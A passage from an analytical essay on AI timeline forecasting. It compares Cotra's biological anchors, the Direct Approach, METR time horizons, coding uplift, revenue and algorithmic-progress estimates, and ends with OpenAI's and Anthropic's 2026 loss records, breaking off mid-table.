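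Cotra's report gives a figure of 10^41 for evolution, though some later summaries give 10^45. A developer might need less, because population sizes depended on how much food there was rather than on how many animals it takes to evolve intelligence, and luck often decided which animals survived. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft very well with training equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution by this measure. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out everything that happened in ancestors' bodies outside their neurons.

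Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it best describes the compute needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What the developer must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network, with examples of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
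| Genome | A brain-sized computation with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | A brain-sized network, with examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | A brain-sized network, with examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
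| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

She chose the weights by judgement and said that other people's might reasonably differ.

### How much the choice of anchor matters

The medians in the table are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and the full distribution covers about 20. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) partly defends such a wide estimate on the grounds that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other. A forecaster who keeps only the brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days gets almost the same date as one who uses all the anchors.

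The three anchors below the medium-task anchor have 35% of the probability between them, and everything above it also has 35%, so the median falls near 3 × 10^34 FLOP whether or not the extremes are included. Cotra chose these weights, so this balance is not independent evidence that the median is right. The extremes matter to anyone who wants more than the median, because most of the chance of a very early arrival comes from the lifetime and short-task anchors.

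Rapid growth in effective compute makes even large errors in these estimates less serious. The short-task median is 3,000 times lower than the medium-task one, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would be reached only three and a half years earlier. This benefit lasts only as long as the growth does. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, 10^41 FLOP would cost nearly a billion times the world's annual output, so nobody could reach the evolution anchor without enormously better methods or hardware.

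Language models now provide some evidence on Cotra's H, the length of the examples a model learns from. In pretraining, each example is a single fragment of text, about as short as an example can be, yet language models can now complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that skills learned on short examples carry over to long tasks, which supports Cotra's lower anchors. Reinforcement learning on longer problems has probably raised the average H, but it is unclear by how much. Alexander considers the shortest anchor ruled out, because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and a growing share of those that take hours, without being transformative. He also doubts that years are necessary, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. But his argument confuses H with the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, which is what METR measures.

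### Whether the brain is a good yardstick

Yudkowsky objects to more than the choice of anchor. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's omission of training compute looks like an obvious mistake only to people who grew up with deep learning, and that the next design may use computation in some way that today's forecasters also leave out.

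Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do most things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate slow parallel parts by processing them one after another, but slow parts can't run a long sequence of steps quickly. Precise components can also imitate noisy ones more efficiently than the reverse. He adds that the brain uses around half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. This last argument is weaker, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing unnecessary operations.

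Existing models give his view some support. Llama 3.1, which did well in Jones and Bergen's imitation games, uses about two FLOP for each of its 405 billion parameters every time it processes a fragment of text. At human reading speed, that is about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is a few times Cotra's estimate for a mouse and 2,500 times less than her brain-sized model. Cotra had written that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice, and that this did not seem obviously wrong. Llama is hard to compare with a mouse, because a mouse can find food and escape from a cat, while Llama can hold a conversation. Similar amounts of computation seem able to produce very different abilities.

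Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the anchors serve as a soft upper bound even if they don't describe the design that succeeds, because once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by known methods, they will probably have reached transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. He also defended Moravec's forecast that human-level AI was a few decades away. Most people in 1988 would have said it was nowhere close, so the forecast looked impressive by comparison, at least to someone who, like Karnofsky, expected transformative AI around 2060.

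An upper bound of this kind holds only if the compute-intensive method it assumes would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, because he expected a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". GPT-3's successors have far surpassed that level, which makes the bound more credible, although developers added reinforcement learning and longer thinking as well as scale. Nobody has tested the bound directly, since 3 × 10^34 FLOP is more than 100 million times the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

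## Estimating the compute needed from the performance of existing models

Forecasters can also estimate the compute requirement from the performance of existing AI models instead of from the brain. They measure how performance rises with effective compute, choose a level of performance that counts as human-level, and extend the trend until it reaches that level. Choosing the level is the hard part. Unlike a brain-based anchor, which gives only the compute needed for human-level AI, the trend also predicts how well next year's models will perform, so anyone can check the forecast along the way.

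### From prediction error to convincing text

The Direct Approach, a method from Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), estimates how much training compute a language model would need to write scientific papers that an expert cannot tell from a scientist's. The test is based on Turing's idea of imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model that passes it must be at least as competent as the scientist.

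Because human writing is partly unpredictable, prediction error has a floor, and a model's error above it measures how much its text differs from human text. This excess error also determines how quickly a judge can tell the two apart, because each fragment of text, or token, gives an ideal judge that much evidence on average. For a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, the relation is:

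tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ excess error

The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than an ideal judge. The figure 1.76 comes from the 90% threshold, and a stricter threshold would raise it.

To find the excess error, Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had fitted in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla:

error = E + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

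Here E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer divides C FLOP optimally between model size and text, the excess error is about 1,070 × C^(−0.154).

The median settings were a length of about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four scientific papers, and a slowdown of 53. The excess error must therefore be 1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000, or 0.0044, which the scaling law implies would take a training run of about 10^35 FLOP with 2023 methods. Chinchilla's excess error was about 0.24, so an expert would have recognised its writing after about 390 tokens, or 300 words.

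Because the exponent is small, the answer is very sensitive to the settings. Text ten times as long requires about three million times the compute. If the judge needed to see only one typical paper of 5,600 tokens, the requirement would fall from 10^35 to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The answer is just as sensitive to the slowdown, whose 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. Moving from one to the other changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI took these values from a poll of its own staff and called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective setting, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognise a model's text.

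Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound because a model can do a job well without resembling a person. A program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would use. A model is much less likely to pass for a skilled person while doing the job badly. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, since most games end sooner. Developers may also find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people who reason. The bound still depends on the scaling law, which would have to hold for 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and for scientific papers as well as the internet text on which DeepMind fitted it.

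To turn the bound into a forecast, Epoch AI moved every value in the distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^35 became about 10^32. Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warned that these dates were the output of an extrapolation and not its considered view.

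The bound now looks very loose, at least for programming. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2023, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods. The formula implies that an expert could distinguish such a model's output from a person's after about 1,400 tokens, yet current models write working programs many times that length. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward code that works, whether or not it resembles human code.

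### Time horizons

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project considered benchmark results better evidence than comparisons with the brain about how much compute human-level AI needs. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relies on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

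The model converts this trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The forecaster then chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon. Nobody knows which horizon to choose, and the AI Futures Project has since said that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

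In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required at 80% reliability from three years to one. The update also shortened the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At 4.5 months per doubling, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the forecast date forward by only seven months.

The shape of the trend can matter more. A horizon that starts at eight hours and doubles every 4.5 months would reach one working year (2,000 hours) after 36 months and a hundred working years after 66. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach those lengths after 26 and 35 months, and would become infinite after 45.

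The AI Futures Project expects the trend in time horizons to bend upward somewhat, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. AI could also speed up the research that improves it. Shortages of chips, energy, investment or skilled staff could instead bend the trend downward. METR's measurements up to 2025 are not enough to determine the combined effect, and forecasters who disagree about the bend can get very different dates from the same data.

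### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined the downward case. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments whose number is limited by compute rather than by researchers. A slowdown in compute then does damage twice, by shrinking training runs and by slowing the search for better methods. Since both compute and horizons had grown at steady rates, they derived a simple rule:

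future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. If compute growth fell to 1.8-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months.

To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each use the same training methods across sizes. Horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales over four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. But they did not consider the evidence decisive. They inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does, and saw some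 levelling off among the largest models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder targets because AI would still be far from them when the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI researchers could not improve algorithms quickly without much more compute, which rules out the possibility that matters most to the AI Futures Project. Horizons have also been growing faster than the seven-month trend. Unless compute growth has accelerated to match, something besides compute is probably contributing.

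### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to fix the requirement, coding uplift and company revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers who use it, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

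Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues get May 2028 from these settings.

Other plausible settings give very different dates. The last column below converts the wait into effective compute, assuming that it grows tenfold a year.

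| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives | Effective compute needed, as a multiple of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 | 550 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 | 700 |
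| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | 53 | January 2031 | 24,000 |

The target matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. Lowering the present uplift to 1.2 adds a year, and combining that with a slower doubling time adds more than two and a half years.

Kokotajlo's settings imply a requirement somewhat below Cotra's anchors for brain-sized networks. If methods have improved threefold a year, matching 60 times the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 would take about 4 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra's median for a brain-sized network trained on short tasks was 10^31 FLOP. A lower figure makes sense, because an Automated Coder only has to write software, while Cotra was estimating the compute for transformative AI.

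In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. The forecaster enters the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the point on the curve at which AI can do the whole range of tasks. The doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. According to figures a reader copied from the AI Futures Project's forecast page, Kokotajlo's median by this method was October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula gives.

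Another reader questioned whether uplift measures the right thing, since a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster may still be useless without them. To replace the programmers, a manager would need AI that could plan a system and set it up, in addition to writing its parts. One reply was that AI will take over the work gradually, so rising uplift shows how close it is to doing everything. That seems reasonable while AI keeps taking over larger pieces of the job, but programmers could stay employed at any uplift if a small part of the work still required people.

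### How much AI speeds up programmers now

The current uplift from AI is hard to measure, and the best-designed studies give the lowest figures. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on some of their tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

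Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. In September 2025, 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25. Another survey, which Anthropic published in April 2026, covered a stronger model called Mythos Preview and found a geometric mean uplift of 4. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

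The AI Futures Project acknowledges that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much their own product helps them, but argues that this matters less for the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. However, the two surveys used different kinds of average and probably different groups of staff, and the starting figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it affects the doubling time substantially. If the true median in 2025 had been 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

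A less subjective measure is how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

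researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result depends little on how well code substitutes for other research work. In one case, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding and write code 23 times as fast; in another, they spend 83% of their time coding and write it 4.8 times as fast. The researcher uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases. The same amount of code can come from a large speed-up in work that has become less valuable or a smaller speed-up in work worth doing more of, so the size of the speed-up and the change in the work's value nearly cancel.

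Even the lower of those coding speed-ups is more than twice Kokotajlo's starting value. The higher one exceeds his target of 20, although Anthropic still relies on human programmers. This suggests that lines of code exaggerate the gain, that the target is too low, or both. Developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting by a factor near the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with important code, lowers Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would not otherwise have written, such as a tool that displays the links between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

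### Revenue

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift. The simplest calculation in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from about $20 billion a year for a leading AI company in 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would take six years to grow 5,000-fold and reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, near the end of 2031. With sixfold annual growth it would take less than five years, and with twofold growth more than 12.

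An AI company would presumably have an Automated Coder long before its revenue equalled the world's output, but how long before is unclear. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests watching for when revenue from AI coding passes the combined income of all software engineers. In the calculation above, lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $1 trillion would bring the date forward by more than three years.

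The August version of the model links revenue to ability instead of time, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has recently risen about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project guesses how much revenue would accompany an Automated Coder, finds the corresponding score and converts it into effective compute. This lets the forecast slow down if data-centre construction does. The project's forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, so their medians for the current rate were only five- to sevenfold a year.

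Revenue also changes for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calculates that this rate would mean about 80-fold growth in a year, and treats that projection as absurd. Readers of the August forecast pointed out that adoption and generous financing could raise revenue without any improvement in AI, and that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved. A company can also earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips.

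### Three methods and the same forecasters

Each author weights the three methods separately, and they give uplift the most weight overall. They consider the required uplift clearer than the required horizon or revenue, and they think uplift grows more like a steady exponential than the horizon does. In Kokotajlo's mixture, uplift has a weight of 49.9%.

The three methods gave quite similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said that he had guessed the settings before calculating the results, and became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. But he already had a date in mind when he made the guesses, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift settings. All three methods use the same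 projections of future effective compute, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together.

The authors' own forecasts differed far more than the methods did. In August, their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. They had the same data and model, so the gap came from the settings they chose and what they thought the model left out. Changes to the model have mattered at least as much as new data. When the project rebuilt the model in 2025, the date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the authors changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research.

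Within three months, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up progress more than the August forecast had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

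The estimate is at least consistent with Kwa's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that overall progress rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, because compute also limits research. A 1.7-fold speed-up would then require a researcher uplift of about 2.6. In November, everyone who wrote the update said that AI good enough to replace every human researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. A simple extrapolation of self-reported uplift still gave mid-2028.

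## Estimating how far better algorithms reduce the requirement

Cotra's anchors and the AI Futures Project's trends each give an amount of effective compute. Developers need chips for only part of it, because algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP required. The main estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to about sixfold a year.

Researchers measure how far better algorithms reduce the compute requirement by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and recording the least training compute any model used to reach that level in each year.

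### From one image test to many benchmarks

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in 2020. They estimated how much training compute was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). That means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The comparison is simple and hard to dispute, but it covers only one task at one rather low level of accuracy.

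Language models are harder to compare directly because they seldom reach exactly the same error. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others fitted a scaling law to results from hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They let each parameter and each word of training text count for more in later years, and estimated how much more from the data. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given error halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which forecasters usually round to three. Halving times from five to 14 months were plausible, equivalent to yearly reductions from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold.

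Ho's 2024 study estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. Parker Whitfill has since argued that this may be around ten times too high, because a model's compute and its measured efficiency tend to rise together, so the fit cannot cleanly separate them. If so, the gain would be about 2,200-fold over 11 years, or roughly twofold a year.

The highest of the main estimates uses test scores instead of prediction error. Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score almost nothing on it and later ones nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

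score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can compare two models that have never taken the same one. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Set against the models' training compute, the scale implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

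Over four years, threefold annual progress compounds to a factor of 81 (3^4), and sixfold annual progress to a factor of 1,296 (6^4). The last two columns of the table below show how long a developer would take to increase effective compute 10,000-fold, first with training runs of constant size and then with runs that grow 4.1-fold a year, the recent rate for notable models.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Gain in four years | Years to gain 10,000-fold, constant training compute | Years to gain 10,000-fold, training compute growing 4.1-fold a year |
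|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition) | 9 | 17 | 4.7 |
| 2-fold (language models, after Whitfill's correction) | 16 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold (language models) | 81 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 6-fold (38 benchmarks) | 1,296 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold brings the date forward by less than ten months if compute keeps growing, and by more than three years if it stops. Cotra's 2020 report assumed slower progress than any row of the table, which made its dates much too late.

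Part of the gap between threefold and sixfold arises because prediction error reflects only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a finished model think for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, just above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model without that kind of reasoning. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from developers moving computation from training to inference.

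### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Their product was a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced after 2017, but a model with all of the components was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Even with published figures for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

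Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives 77 times less.

This happens when the new design has a larger exponent in its scaling law. Suppose the removable part of the error is k × C^(−b) for the old design and k × C^(−b′) for the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the amount at which the two do equally well. To match the new design at C, the old one needs C^(b′/b), so

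efficiency gain = C^(b′/b − 1)

If b′ is 20% larger than b, the gain is tenfold when C is 10^5 and a hundredfold when C is 10^10. The measured gain therefore grows tenfold between those two runs even if no one invents anything new in between.

The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others advised developers to put most of any increase into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. This improvement also depends on scale, because the two rules give similar results for small training runs and diverge for large ones.

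Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the compute levels of 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the better division of compute a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These figures are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. It is also unclear how many developers ever followed the 2020 rule. The experiments support the claim that the gain grows with scale much better than they support any estimate of its size in a given year.

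The result undermines the assumption that algorithms and compute are separate multipliers. Under E = S × P × A, A keeps growing at its usual rate when spending halts. But if much of A comes from methods that work better in larger runs, its growth slows too. Whitfill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by assuming that researchers need more compute to test new ideas. Dependence on scale would slow A's growth even if researchers kept finding new ideas.

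The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is the baseline. With the exponents in the example above, if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the new design's measured efficiency relative to the old one rises by a third each year, even without new ideas. If the baseline is the new design a year earlier, the measured gain is zero.

This matters most for the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil over whether AI could improve its own methods enormously on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought addresses it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In many models the answer depends on a ratio:

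r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

When r is above 1, each round of improvement by AI researchers makes the next round faster. Past growth in compute may have inflated the numerator of r. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if it tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might be only 2.5-fold, which is the relevant figure when the number of chips is fixed.

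The correction removes about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. But Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. This seems a good defence of estimates based on the companies' own comparisons, but a weaker one of estimates that go back to 2012, where the baseline is a design that nobody would now use.

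### Better data

Epoch AI argues that better training data explains much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Cleaner or more instructive text lets a model reach the same score with less computation, so it raises A just as a better network design does.

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers could not detect this, because they compared designs without varying the choice of data. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of gains of up to threefold from better data selection and 1.68-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, but left both out of their total as too uncertain. Including both in full would raise the total from 3,360 to about 17,000, not far below 22,000. On that estimate, data was a useful but fairly small part of progress up to 2023. Epoch AI's case is probably stronger for the years since, when developers have paid experts to write problems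 and solutions and have used existing models to write and filter training text.

Progress through better data also makes compute requirements harder to measure. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, the figure for the smaller model's training compute may leave out the FLOP used to write that data. The smaller model then looks very efficient, although its developer could not have produced it without the larger one.

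### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outside researchers had to estimate most of this from published models and guesses about private ones. On November 22 of that year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of modern AI consists of ways to harness the intelligence that comes from one process, pretraining, and that progress in pretraining is therefore the thing to track.

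The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the prediction error, or loss, in a scaling law. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text.

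OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that they had not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

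METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is more surprising under a scaling law, because steady growth in effective compute should produce smaller and smaller falls in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times.

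The contrast is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 appeared almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing capacity it had been unable to use. If that is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 in 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate and less than a third of its later one.

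The measurements may also have exaggerated the early stagnation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If each new token carries 10% more text, loss per token rises by about 10% even when the model predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The change could hide progress between 2023 and 2025, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small.

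Estimating a rate of algorithmic progress from this record requires two numbers that OpenAI's chart doesn't give. The first is the floor below which loss cannot fall. With the exponent of the Chinchilla scaling law, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about six times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 270 times if it is 0.65. The second is the FLOP used to train each model, which Raschka also wished to see. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

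Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, so measuring algorithmic progress by loss would show close to none between them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

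Capability indices did not show as large an acceleration as OpenAI's losses. On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that this was because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one token at a time, whereas a model taking a test can write out a long chain of reasoning first, so large differences in one measure need not match differences in the other.

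Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. At METR's recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate. It is much harder to forecast what a model could do at 0.69. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

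### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4 Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and some of the missing information about compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time, which Kaplan attributed to rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. It covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

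Kaplan's statement changes how forecasters should divide past progress between compute and algorithms. Suppose a leading model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, and tests show that a 2026 model performs as well as one trained with 2023 methods on 10^28 FLOP. Effective compute would then have grown 1,000-fold, and any of that growth that didn't come from using more compute must have come from better algorithms.

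| Training compute of the 2026 model | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Algorithmic progress a year |
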